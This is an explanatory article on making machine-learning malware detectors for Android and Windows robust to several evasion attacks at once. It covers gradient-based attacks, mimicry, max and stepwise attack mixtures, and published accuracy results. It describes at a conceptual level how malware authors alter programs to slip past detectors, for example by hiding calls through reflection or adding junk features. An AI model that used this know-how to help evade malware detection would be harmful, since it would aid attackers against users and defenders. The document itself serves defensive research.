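# Training Android and Windows malware detectors against several evasion attacks at once

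## How malware detectors are evaded and how adversarial training responds

Malware detectors distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones. They once relied mostly on hand-written rules, but many now use machine learning, in which a model adjusts its parameters to fit a large collection of programs labeled malicious or benign. Such a detector depends on statistical patterns, which a malware author can exploit. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters a malicious program after the detector's training has finished, so that the detector labels it benign even though it still does harm. The altered program is called an *adversarial example*.

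*Adversarial training* is a standard response to evasion. The defender computes adversarial examples against the model while it learns, and trains it to classify them as malicious. In *REPLICANT*, a study of attacks on Android detectors, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) count it among the few defenses that have held up consistently in experiments. But the defender has to choose a method for computing the examples, and a detector that withstands one method can fail almost completely against another. Researchers have therefore tried training against several attacks together. Whether that prevents these failures depends a good deal on what the detector takes as input and how an attacker can change that input.

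### From a program to a vector

An Android app comes as an APK, a zip archive. One file inside it, AndroidManifest.xml, declares the app's name, its components and the permissions it requests. Another, classes.dex, holds the compiled code. An analysis tool can check both files for a fixed list of properties, or *features*, without running the app. Many studies take their list from *Drebin* (2014), which introduced a detector light enough to run on a phone. It caught 94% of the malware in a large dataset with few false alarms. Four groups of Drebin features come from the manifest: hardware, requested permissions, application components, and intents (the messages through which components communicate). Four more come from the code and cover restricted system calls, the permissions the code actually uses, calls that reach sensitive data, and network addresses.

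Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, kept the 10,000 most frequent of these features. They represented each app as a row of 10,000 digits, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. Of these features, 8,619 record application components and only 251 come from the code.

Windows programs can go through the same process. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) parsed Portable Executable files, the standard Windows program format, and recorded which system functions each file calls. They found 22,761 different functions, so they represented each file as a vector of that length.

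A neural network classifies the vector. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function, and the last layer produces a probability for each of the two labels. These networks are small by current standards. Li and Li used two hidden layers of 160 units, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues used three of 300. Training lowers the *loss*, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks.

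### What an attacker can change

Adding a feature turns a 0 into a 1. The attacker can declare an extra permission in the manifest, or insert a system call into junk code that doesn't affect what the malware does. Turning a 1 into a 0 is harder, because the malware may need whatever the feature records. *PAD* (Li, Cui et al., 2023) gives the example of an app that texts information about the phone to a stranger. The app needs the function that sends texts, but it can call that function through *reflection*, a Java mechanism for looking up a function by name while the program runs. This removes the direct call from the code, and the app still sends the message. The attacker can't remove the permission in a similar way, because an app that stops requesting the right to send texts can no longer send them.

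Even adding to an app can break it. Li and Li point out that a content provider, a component that shares data with other apps, corrupts the APK if it lacks a valid address. Renaming a component requires correcting every reference to it elsewhere in the app. An attacker also cannot directly change the features that record which permissions an app uses, because their values depend on the permissions it requests and the restricted calls it makes.

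Researchers usually represent these constraints as a *box*, which gives each feature a lower and an upper limit. If a feature is 0 and the attacker can add it, its limits are 0 and 1. If the attacker cannot change a feature, both limits equal its current value. Every 0/1 vector within the limits counts as an allowed version of the malware, and the changes that produce these vectors form the *manipulation set*. Al-Dujaili and colleagues allowed only additions. With three features and a program at (1, 0, 0), this gives four vectors: the original, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Each additional absent feature doubles the number of vectors.

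The box is a simplification, as Li and Li acknowledge, because it treats features as independent. The vectors belong to *feature space*, while actual programs belong to *problem space*, and moving from the first to the second is difficult. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) explains that the numbers in a feature vector are easy to change, but the vector cannot be run, and translating it back may produce a program that does not work.

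*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why changes to a feature vector are hard to reproduce in a real program. Feature extraction discards information and has no exact inverse, so a given vector may match many programs or none. Editing a real program also introduces *side-effect features*. For example, an attacker who inserts a system call must supply valid parameters and import the call's dependencies, which can activate other features. If x is the original vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the finished program has the vector x + δ + η. The side effects are not chosen by following a gradient, so they can help or hinder the attack.

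Pierazzi and colleagues also set four conditions for a usable attack. The attacker must be able to make the edits, the program must keep its behavior, it must look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must survive routine cleaning such as the removal of dead code. They proved that a successful attack in feature space is necessary for one in problem space, but sufficient only if the attacker also has program edits that can produce every allowed feature vector exactly.

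The necessary half of that result implies that if no vector in the box evades the detector, no program whose vector lies in the box does either. This gives defenders a reason to train on vectors, which takes far less work than rebuilding apps. Li and colleagues justify training in feature space this way, and accept that a detector guarding against vectors that no real app could produce may lose some accuracy on ordinary apps. The argument is sound, but it assumes that training has dealt with the worst vector in the box, which is hard to find.

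### The min-max objective

Adversarial training sets one optimization inside another. In the form that Li and colleagues use, the defender solves

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max L(θ, x′, 1) ], with u ≤ x′ ≤ v.

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is a program's vector, y is its true label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign), L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The first term is the ordinary training loss on unaltered programs. In the second term, the *inner maximization* searches the box between the limits u and v for the version x′ on which the network's loss is highest, keeping the label "malicious." The *outer minimization* then adjusts θ to reduce the total. Only malware goes through the inner search, because the developer of a harmless app doesn't want a detector to flag it.

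The weight β sets how much the altered malware counts in training. Li and colleagues set it to 0.01 for AT-MaxMA, a network trained against several attacks, because a large weight lowered accuracy on unaltered apps too much. Li and Li had used no weight, which amounts to β = 1. Al-Dujaili and colleagues replaced the malware in each training batch with its altered version, so the unaltered malware contributed no separate term. For each small batch, their procedure alters the malware against the current network and then takes one training step. The inner search has to be repeated for each batch because altered examples go out of date as the network changes.

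That search is hard for two reasons. First, the features are discrete, so a method that searches over fractional values must eventually round them to 0s and 1s, and rounding can undo its progress. Trying every combination is infeasible, since 100 addable features allow about 10³⁰ vectors. Li and colleagues describe the search for the best discrete change as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Second, a neural network's loss is not concave in its input. It has many separate peaks, and a search that climbs from the original program may stop on a low one.

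Al-Dujaili and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for a smoothly varying loss, a parameter update computed at the true inner maximum lowers the worst-case loss. This is not guaranteed when the search for that maximum is approximate. If the search keeps missing a certain kind of evasive vector, the network never trains on that kind.

### The main attacks

An attacker's knowledge of the detector limits which searches are possible. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters and defenses. A *black-box* attacker sees only the labels it returns. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, and may, for example, know the features and training data but not the parameters, or know the classifier but not a second model that flags tampered inputs. Defenders mostly test against white-box attacks, on the principle that security should not rest on secrecy.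 Secrecy is also weak protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target. McFadden and colleagues combined a substitute model with label-only queries and evaded seven Android detectors with an average success rate of 78.8%.

Most white-box attacks use the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as each feature's value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Al-Dujaili and colleagues repeated this 50 times with a step of 0.02, just enough to move a feature from 0 to 1, and then rounded the values using either a fixed threshold (dFGSM) or random ones (rFGSM).

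Bit gradient ascent (BGA) keeps every feature at 0 or 1. At each step it switches on every absent feature whose gradient is at least ‖g‖/√m, where ‖g‖ is the length of the whole gradient vector and m is the number of features. Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) switches on only the absent feature with the largest gradient at each step. Both methods keep the highest-loss vector they find. The Grosse attack also only adds features, but it picks them by their effect on the network's output probabilities.

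Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps, can remove features as well as add them, and moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. Its versions differ in how they scale a step. The l1 version puts the whole step into the feature with the largest gradient, the l2 version spreads it in proportion to the gradient, and the l-infinity version changes every feature by the same amount, as FGSM does. Li and Li also use PGD-Adam, which sets the step sizes with Adam, a common training algorithm.

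These choices produce very different malware. Li and Li found that, against an undefended network, the l-infinity version changed about 2,773 features on average, while a saliency-map attack (JSMA) that adds one feature at a time changed fewer than five. Training on one kind of example may do little to help a network detect the other.

Two further attacks steer malware toward benign software. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, noticed that plain gradient descent can end in regions with almost no training data, where the classifier's score is unreliable and the attacker cannot count on success. They had the attacker minimize

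g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

instead, within a maximum distance from the original. Here g is the maliciousness score and the xᵢ are n benign samples. The kernel k is large when x lies close to a benign sample, h sets how close counts as close, and λ sets the strength of the pull. This is gradient descent with kernel density estimation, or GDKDE. It may need more changes than plain descent, but it is less likely to get stuck without evading. A *mimicry attack* needs no gradient at all. The attacker takes a benign app as a guide and makes the malware's vector resemble it as far as the box allows, then repeats this with other guides and keeps a version that evades. "Mimicry x30" means 30 guides.

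### A worked example

Suppose a detector uses only five features. It adds up their weights, subtracts 1.5, and labels a program malicious if the total is positive. The numbers are invented, and a real network has more layers, but the mechanics are the same.

| Feature | Value | Allowed change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requests permission to send texts | 1 | none | +1 |
| 2. Calls the text-sending function directly | 1 | hide | +3 |
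| 3. Uses the camera | 0 | add | −0.5 |
| 4. Checks the network status | 0 | add | −3 |
| 5. Uses reflection | 0 | add | +1 |

The malware starts at (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) with a score of 2.5, which the logistic function converts to a 92% probability that it is malicious. Bit coordinate ascent would add feature 4, which would lower the score to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so the detector would classify the malware as benign.

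Setting feature 2 to 0 would also give a score of −0.5. But the attacker hides the call through reflection, which switches on feature 5 and brings the score to +0.5, so the detector still catches the program. This edit cannot produce the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which would evade the detector.

For the training update, the defender labels the successful version, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), as malicious and computes how each parameter affects the loss. The update raises the constant and the weights of the three features that are present. With a learning rate of 0.1, each rises by about 0.06, and the probability for this version goes from 38% to 44%. Further steps would raise it above 50%. They would also weaken the network-status check as evidence that an app is harmless, so some harmless apps that perform the check may be classified as malicious.

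### Measuring gains and costs

The *false positive rate* is the share of benign programs that the detector flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of malware it misses. *F1* is twice the number of malware samples caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. It is sensitive to the false positive rate when most programs are benign. Li and Li's Drebin data contain about 7.5 benign apps for each malicious one. At that ratio, a detector with a 4% false positive rate and a 2% false negative rate classifies about 96% of apps correctly, but its F1 is only about 86% because it raises about 30 false alarms for every 100 malware samples.

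*Accuracy under attack* is the share of attacked malware that the defense still catches, and *attack success rate*, or evasion rate, is the share that gets through, so the two add up to 100% over the same samples. An evasion rate can include malware that the detector would have missed anyway. In Al-Dujaili and colleagues' Windows tests, the ordinary network missed 8.1% of unaltered malware, and four of the five attacks they tried raised the evasion rate to 99.7%. Training against bit coordinate ascent held that attack's evasion rate to 7.9%, but malware altered by FGSM with fixed rounding still evaded the retrained network 99.5% of the time.

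## Building one training attack out of several

Training on a single attack can leave a detector vulnerable to others. One remedy is to run several attacks on each malware sample during training and train the network on the result where it performs worst. Li and Li did this for Android detectors in 2020 and called it a *mixture of attacks*. The defender still has to decide which attacks to include, what changes they may make, and how to combine their results.

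### Which attacks to include

Li and Li trained against four versions of PGD:

| Attack | Steps per sample | Step size | What one step does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-l1 | 50 | 1.0 | Changes one whole feature |
| PGD-l2 | 100 | 1.0 | Spreads the change in proportion to the gradient |
| PGD-l-infinity | 100 | 0.01 | Moves every feature by 0.01 |
| PGD-Adam | 100 | 0.02 | Moves each feature by an amount that Adam sets, from a random start |

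These settings affect what malware each attack can produce. In 50 steps, the l1 attack can change at most 50 features. The l-infinity attack can change thousands, but each feature needs all 100 steps to get from 0 to 1. Each attack ends by rounding its result to the nearest allowed vector of 0s and 1s.

Changing one feature at a time is a disadvantage in image classification, where an attack may need to adjust many pixels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore designed an l1 attack that changes many pixels per step. The disadvantage is smaller for malware, because turning a single 0 into a 1 is already a complete change and a few such changes can defeat an undefended network.

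A defender could in principle include every known attack, but Li and Li used only gradient-based ones because they are fast. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of all 10,000 features at once. Their salt-and-pepper attack flips features at random, without using gradients. In their tests, it could try up to 1,000 noise levels for each sample and repeat this ten times.

All four attacks depend on the gradient, so they can all fail together. Tramèr and Boneh saw this when they trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. The network appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they added attacks that use no gradients. It had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Below that threshold its loss was flat, so the gradient did not indicate that a larger change would succeed, a problem called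 *gradient masking*.

Malware detectors could have the same problem, because the gradient at 0 describes the effect of a tiny increase, whereas the attacker moves the feature all the way to 1. Li and Li tested their detectors against gradient-free attacks, partly to catch such failures, but they didn't train the network on those attacks.

### Which changes to allow

An attacker might only add features, or might also hide some that are already present. Li and Li argue that the defender should train on the union of all the changes an attacker could make. Their justification is a short theorem about two manipulation sets, M₁ and M₂:

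if M₁ ⊆ M₂, then L(F(h(M₁; x)), y) ≤ L(F(h(M₂; x)), y).

Here h is an attack, M is the set of changes it can choose from, h(M; x) is the version of the malware x it produces, F is the network's output, y is the label "malicious" and L is the loss. According to the theorem, an attack with more changes to choose from produces a loss at least as high as one with fewer.

M₂ also permits every version of the malware that M₁ permits, including the one with the highest loss, so the highest loss under M₂ can't be lower than the highest under M₁. Li and Li therefore used a single large set that permits both additions and removals, whereas two earlier Android studies had permitted only additions.

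The second step assumes that the attack finds the highest loss in whatever set it searches. Real attacks don't always do so, and a larger set can then make the result worse. For example, an attack might add one feature at a time, always the one that raises the loss most, and stop when no addition helps. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9 with feature A, 0.6 with feature C, and 1.6 with both. If A and C are the only options, the attack adds A, then C, and reaches 1.6. If the attack can also add feature B, which gives a loss of 1.0 by itself and less when combined with A, C or both, it adds B first and stops at 1.0, even though adding A and C instead would still give 1.6.

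Li and Li acknowledge that the theorem strictly requires an exact search. They report that their PGD attacks followed it well in preliminary experiments, which is some reassurance but no guarantee for any particular sample. A defender could guard against the problem by also searching the smaller sets and keeping the best result. Li and Li's general algorithm allows this, but four attacks on three sets would require twelve searches per sample.

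### Keeping the strongest result

The simplest way to combine attacks is the *max* strategy, which Li and Li adapted from Tramèr and Boneh. For each malware sample in a training batch, the defender runs every attack separately, starting from the original vector and using the current network. The defender then computes the loss on each result, keeps the version with the highest loss and discards the rest. With attacks h₁ to hₙ and one manipulation set M, the version that goes into training is

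x′ = hₖ(M; x), where k = argmaxᵢ L(F(hᵢ(M; x)), 1).

The network then takes one training step on the unaltered batch together with these versions. Li and Li call a single network trained this way AT-MA. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a similar network, AT-MaxMA, with only the l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks.

The choice of attack can differ from one sample to the next. Suppose that two attacks produce these losses on two malware samples:

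| | Attack A | Attack B | Version that max keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | B, with a loss of 1.7 |
| Sample 2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | A, with a loss of 2.1 |
| Mean | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to "malicious," attack A's loss of 0.4 on sample 1 corresponds to a probability of 67%, so the attack fails. Attack B's loss of 1.7 corresponds to 18%, so it evades detection. On sample 2, attack A lowers the probability to 12% and evades detection, while attack B leaves it at 74% and fails. A defender who trains only against A, the better single attack, trains on a mean loss of 1.25 and sees one successful evasion. Under the max strategy, which uses the stronger attack on each sample, the mean loss is 1.9 and both samples evade detection.

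Adding an attack to the list can't lower the loss that max finds on a given network, because the earlier results remain available (attacks with random starts may vary a little between runs). This holds even when every search is imperfect, whereas the theorem about manipulation sets does not. However, the highest loss that the listed attacks find may be well below the highest in the box. The mixture also misses any kind of evasive vector that all of the listed attacks miss.

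The strategy also has a different role here than in image classification. Tramèr and Boneh gave each attack its own region to search. The l-infinity attack could change every pixel slightly, while the l1 attack had a limit on the total change and could concentrate it on a few pixels. A network that resisted every change in one region could still fail in another, so the defender needed both attacks even if each search was perfect. Li and Li's four attacks all search the same box, so if any one of them always found the worst vector, the other three would be redundant. Combining them protects against individual searches that miss it.

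This difference matters for one of Tramèr and Boneh's more pessimistic results, which concerns an artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues introduced. In that task, one feature is a strong clue and many others are weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue withstands small changes to every feature but not one large change, while the reverse is true of a classifier that adds up the weak clues. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier on this task can do better than a constant guess when its error is averaged over the two kinds of attack. Their proof shows that two kinds of robustness can require different features, and adding attacks to training can't remove that conflict. The proof depends on the particular data and on the size of the two regions, so Android detectors don't necessarily face the same limit.

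### The worst case or the average

A defender can also train on the results of all the attacks, rather than just the strongest result, and average their losses. In the example above, the average is (0.4 + 1.7 + 2.1 + 0.3) / 4 = 1.125. This is lower than the mean loss from attack A alone because attack B's results count equally and have a mean loss of 1.0.

The two strategies correspond to different measures of error. Tramèr and Boneh define the *max* error as the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds, and the *average* error as the mean of the attacks' separate success rates. In the example, each attack succeeds on one of the two samples, so the average error is 50%, but the max error is 100% because at least one attack succeeds on each sample. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the max error is the more natural measure for security, because an attacker can use whichever method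 works on a given input.

In experiments on images, training on the max doesn't always give the lower max error, though Tramèr and Boneh found a small advantage for it. Against the attack that worked best on each input, the network trained with max classified 52.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 49.9% for the network trained with averaging. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 61.1% and 59.4%.

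Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained their own versions and tested them with a wider range of attacks, restarting most of the attacks ten times. Max again did better on the digits, by 42.1% to 34.9%, but averaging did better on the photographs, by 40.6% to 34.9%.

They attribute this inconsistency to training that settles on a poor compromise between the attacks. On the digits, they had to stop training with max after four passes through the data because the network was becoming biased toward l-infinity robustness. Max also depended heavily on the settings, and only 10% of the combinations they tried gave more than 40% accuracy in a somewhat lighter test. One possible reason is that max keeps only the strongest attack's result for each sample, while averaging keeps them all in the training data. If one attack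 is the strongest on nearly every sample for a while, the network trains little against the others.

Neither Li and Li nor Li and colleagues trained an averaging version of their malware detectors, so their experiments don't show whether max or averaging works better on 0/1 features. The case for max is that it matches what an attacker would do. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the reversal on CIFAR10 suggests that a defender should try both.

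### Repeating the mixture

Under the max strategy, each attack starts from the original malware and works alone. An attack that reaches a low peak of the loss stops there, even if a different kind of step would lead higher. The *iterated max* lets one attack continue from where another ended. It begins with the original vector, x₀ = x, and each round runs all the attacks from the previous result:

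xₖ = the version with the highest loss among h₁(M; xₖ₋₁), …, hₙ(M; xₖ₋₁).

Li and Li used up to five rounds and stopped early if the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹. The box doesn't grow between rounds, so later rounds search the same allowed versions from a new starting point.

For sample 1 in the example, attack B gives the higher loss in the first round, 1.7, and the plain max would stop there. In the second round, both attacks start from B's version. Attack A reached a loss of only 0.4 from the original sample, but it might reach 2.4 from there. A third round would then start from A's new version.

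The procedure is greedy because it keeps only one version per round. A version that came second in the first round might have led to a higher final loss. The published rule also compares the new results only with one another, not with the starting version. If every attack overshoots, a round can therefore end with a lower loss than it started with, unless the attacks themselves keep the best version so far.

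Research on images suggests that training a network against the stronger of two attacks can leave it exposed to their combination, though how exposed depends on the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits against small pixel changes and against rotations and shifts. When the attacker could choose whichever of the two worked better on each image, the network classified 83.8% correctly. When the attacker could apply weaker versions of both to the same image, accuracy fell to 62.6%. Mixing l1 and l-infinity changes on photographs had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

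Li and Li trained AT-MA on the plain max and kept the iterated version for testing, where it was considerably harder to resist. Both versions use the same basic attacks, but the iterated one searches for longer and lets the attacks build on one another.

### Choosing a direction at every step

The iterated max switches between attacks only after each has run to the end, but attacks can also be combined at every step. Maini and colleagues introduced this idea for images as *multi steepest descent*. They called separate attacks "myopic" because each explores only its own region, without using the changes that the others permit. Their method keeps a single altered image. At each step, it tries an l1, an l2 and an l-infinity move from that image and keeps the move that gives the highest loss.

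On the digits, a network trained this way classified 58.4% of images correctly under the strongest attack on each image, compared with 42.1% for max. On the photographs, it reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for averaging. The method was also easier to tune, since about 40% of the settings tried on the digits gave more than 50% accuracy in the lighter test.

In *PAD*, Li and colleagues used a similar procedure for malware and called it the *stepwise mixture of attacks*, or SMA. Let δ be the change made to the malware so far. Leaving aside a penalty that comes from PAD's detector of tampered inputs, each step consists of three calculations:

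1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ, and find the direction that raises the loss fastest under each norm: eₚ = argmax ⟨g, e⟩ over all e with ‖e‖ₚ = 1, for p = 1, 2 and ∞.
2. Take a step in each direction and move any value outside the box back to its limit: δₚ = Proj(δ + αₚeₚ), where αₚ is the step size.
3. Round each of the three results to 0s and 1s, compute its loss L(θ, round(x + δₚ), 1), and keep the δₚ with the highest loss.

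These are the same directions that the three PGD attacks follow. For p = 2, the direction is g divided by its length.

Suppose that three features are absent, that the attacker can add any of them, and that the gradient is (0.6, 0.2, 0.3), which has length 0.7. Use a step size of 1 for l1, as Li and Li did, and the sizes from *PAD* for the other two, 0.5 for l2 and 0.02 for l-infinity. The candidates are then:

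| Norm | Change after one step | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| l2 | (0.43, 0.14, 0.21) | (0, 0, 0) |
| l-infinity | (0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (0, 0, 0) |

Only the l1 step still changes a feature after rounding. If adding the first feature raises the loss, the search picks the l1 candidate and discards the fractional progress of the other two. It picks one of the others only when the l1 change would lower the loss. With these step sizes, the search therefore starts out much like a plain l1 attack. The effect is likely to be stronger in a vector with thousands of features, because the l2 step changes each feature by less.

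Candidates are rounded only for the comparison, so that the score reflects vectors that could belong to a real app. Li and colleagues chose this because it gave better robustness in their initial experiments. Multi steepest descent doesn't round, since its pixel values are continuous. It also moves each candidate back into a separate region for its norm, whereas the malware version uses one box for all three. The criticism that separate attacks ignore one another's regions therefore applies less to malware. The remaining advantage of combining the attacks is that the combined attack can switch to another kind of step when one kind stops working.

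The stepwise mixture is greedy, like the iterated max, and isn't necessarily a stronger search. When Li and colleagues attacked AT-MaxMA on the Drebin data, the stepwise mixture evaded it less often than the plain or iterated max, although it also took fewer steps.

### The computing cost

Most of the extra computation comes from gradients. Under Li and Li's settings, the max strategy takes 50 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 350 gradient steps for each malware sample on each pass through the training data. The two networks they trained against a single attack each needed 100. Over 150 passes, the max strategy takes 52,500 gradient steps per sample, compared with 15,000 for a single attack. Training on five full rounds of the iterated max would take 1,750 steps per sample on each pass.

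The share of malware in the data also affects how much computation training takes, because the search alters only malicious apps. In the Drebin data, a batch of 128 apps contains about 15 malicious ones. In Malscan, another Android collection that Li and colleagues used, nearly half of the apps are malicious, so the search has to alter about four times as many apps per batch.

The computation needed for the plain max strategy grows in proportion to the number of attacks, as Tramèr and Boneh note. The three attacks in AT-MaxMA take 50 steps each, or 150 gradients per sample. A stepwise search of 50 steps needs only 50 gradients, because each step derives all three directions from one gradient. It also needs three scoring passes per step, 150 in total, in which the network computes a loss but no gradient. If a gradient takes about three times as much computation as a scoring pass, the stepwise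 search does the work of 300 scoring passes, and the max strategy does the work of a little over 450.

Choosing one attack at random for each training step takes even less computation, about as much as training against a single attack, however many are on the list. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes this method, which Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2020. But over many steps it amounts to training on the average. In the earlier example, its expected loss is 1.125, the same as for averaging, and a sample may go through several passes before the attack that works on it is chosen.

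A defender can also shorten the search. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports experiments that cut multi steepest descent from 50 steps to 30, 20, 10 and 5, with larger steps to compensate. With 10 or 5 steps, increasing the step size helped only up to a point, beyond which it lowered the network's final accuracy under attack. With malware, rounding also limits how short the search can be. Twenty l-infinity steps of 0.02 move a feature from 0 to only 0.4, which rounds back to 0, so the attack would change nothing.

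Li and colleagues measured training times on a single graphics card. Adversarial training took much longer than ordinary training, and training against mixtures, as two of the defenses did, took longer than training against one attack. The slowest defense was PAD-SMA, which uses the stepwise mixture. It also trains a second network to detect tampering, so we can't tell from its total time whether the stepwise search was faster or slower than the plain max.

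## Which gaps the mixture closes and which it leaves

Training against several attacks is worth the extra computation only if the resulting network catches malware that a network trained against one attack would miss. In 2018, Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained Windows detectors against one attack at a time and tested each against the other attacks. Li and Li ran a similar test on Android in 2020 and included AT-MA, the single network trained against the max mixture. AT-MA was much better than its rivals at catching malware with a few well-chosen changes. It was far less reliable against longer searches and malware made to resemble benign apps.

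### One training attack at a time

Al-Dujaili and colleagues took malware from the VirusShare archive and benign programs from download sites. They checked the labels with VirusTotal, which runs dozens of antivirus scanners on a file. A program counted as malicious if more than half of the scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. They used 19,000 programs of each kind and kept 3,800 of each for testing.

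They then trained six networks with the same layers: one ordinary network, one against each of their own four attacks, and one against the Grosse attack. The table gives the percentage of malware that evaded each network. Its last column compares the number of distinct malware vectors, original and altered, used to train each network with the number used to train the ordinary one.

| Trained against | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse | Distinct vectors seen |
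|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 | 1.0 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 | 2.6 |
| rFGSM | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| BGA | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 | 3.5 |
| BCA | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| Grosse | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 1.6 |

Each network resisted the attack it had trained against. In most cases the evasion rate was within half a percentage point of the share of unaltered malware that the network missed. Resistance to other attacks was much less predictable, and sometimes training against one attack protected against a second but not the reverse. The network trained against bit gradient ascent (BGA), which can switch on many features in one step, missed 10.9% of the malware altered by bit coordinate ascent (BCA), which adds one feature per step, but the network trained against BCA missed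 91.8% of the malware altered by BGA.

The best result came from rFGSM, the version of FGSM that rounds with random thresholds. Because the thresholds change each time, the same search can turn one program into many different vectors. Training with rFGSM exposed the network to about four times as many distinct vectors as ordinary training, while BCA added almost none. The average evasion rate over the five attacks falls steadily as this count rises, from 79% for the BCA network to 12% for the rFGSM network. Six networks are too few to establish a rule, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't reflect where the new vectors lie. Still, the pattern suggests that variety in the training examples matters, which is also the reasoning behind a mixture.

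Random rounding did not provide enough variety to stop every attack. The Grosse attack still evaded the rFGSM network 35% of the time, so an attacker who can choose a method would choose that one.

### Few changes or many

Li and Li used two collections of Android apps. Their Drebin data contained 5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign apps. They took another 15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign apps, dated from the second half of 2017, from Androzoo, a large app archive. They reserved a fifth of each collection for testing and attacked 800 randomly chosen malicious apps from that part.

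They compared AT-MA with an undefended network and two networks trained against a single attack. AT-rFGSM trained against l-infinity PGD with random rounding, and AT-Adam trained against PGD-Adam. All four networks had the same layers and read the same 10,000 features. These are their accuracies under attack on Drebin, in percent:

| Attack | Undefended | AT-rFGSM | AT-Adam | AT-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
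| None | 96.63 | 97.25 | 96.63 | 98.38 |
| BGA | 0.00 | 97.25 | 96.63 | 98.38 |
| BCA | 0.00 | 60.75 | 63.38 | 92.00 |
| JSMA | 0.00 | 65.25 | 63.63 | 92.00 |
| Grosse | 0.00 | 58.50 | 63.63 | 92.00 |
| PGD-l1 | 0.00 | 41.50 | 49.00 | 90.13 |
| PGD-l2 | 0.63 | 96.00 | 89.38 | 96.00 |
| PGD-Adam | 0.38 | 93.50 | 89.25 | 96.63 |
| PGD-l-infinity | 0.00 | 48.75 | 74.13 | 72.38 |
| Max mixture | 0.00 | 30.13 | 45.00 | 71.13 |
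| Iterated max mixture | 0.00 | 22.75 | 15.00 | 65.13 |

BGA defeated the undefended network completely, but all the adversarially trained networks caught exactly as much malware under BGA as they did without an attack. A defender who tested AT-rFGSM only with BGA would conclude that it was 97% accurate under attack, but l1 PGD lowers its accuracy to 41.5%.

Apart from l-infinity PGD and the mixtures, the attacks that hurt AT-rFGSM and AT-Adam most change one feature at a time, and neither network had trained against that kind of attack. AT-MA's training mixture includes one, l1 PGD, and AT-MA caught 90% of the malware that l1 PGD altered. It also caught 92% against BCA, JSMA and Grosse, none of which were in its mixture. A training mixture therefore doesn't need every attack that a detector will face, as long as it contains one that makes similar changes.

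This is the clearest gain from the mixture, but its cause is uncertain. Li and Li did not train a network against l1 PGD alone, so the improvement may come from that attack rather than from combining it with others. The Windows results give some reason to think that both kinds of example are necessary. In that study, the network trained only against BCA, the closest equivalent to l1 PGD, failed against attacks that make many changes.

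### Searches that outlast the training

AT-MA's lowest accuracy against a single PGD attack on Drebin was 72.38%, against l-infinity PGD, which was part of its training mixture. When the attacker could choose the best of the four PGD attacks for each app, accuracy fell only to 71.13%, a difference of ten apps out of 800. Almost all of the malware that evaded AT-MA in this test could therefore have done so with the l-infinity attack alone.

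Li and Li suggest that the l-infinity search used in training was too weak to find the examples the network needed. Its 100 steps were only just enough to move a feature from 0 to 1. In the tests, the attack could take up to 1,000 steps of the same size, which was enough to reverse early moves. The l2 attack also went from 100 steps to 1,000, and the l1 attack from 50 to 100. AT-rFGSM trained with an l-infinity search as long as AT-MA's, and it did worse against the longer test attack, at 48.75%.

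On Drebin, repeating the max mixture reduced AT-Adam's accuracy from 45% to 15%, but AT-MA's only from 71% to 65%, so AT-MA kept its advantage under the stronger attack.

Later work on Windows found a similar weakness. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the strongest defense let through 70% of altered malware on average when the attacker could make changes four times as large as those in training, and 9% when training had used the larger changes.

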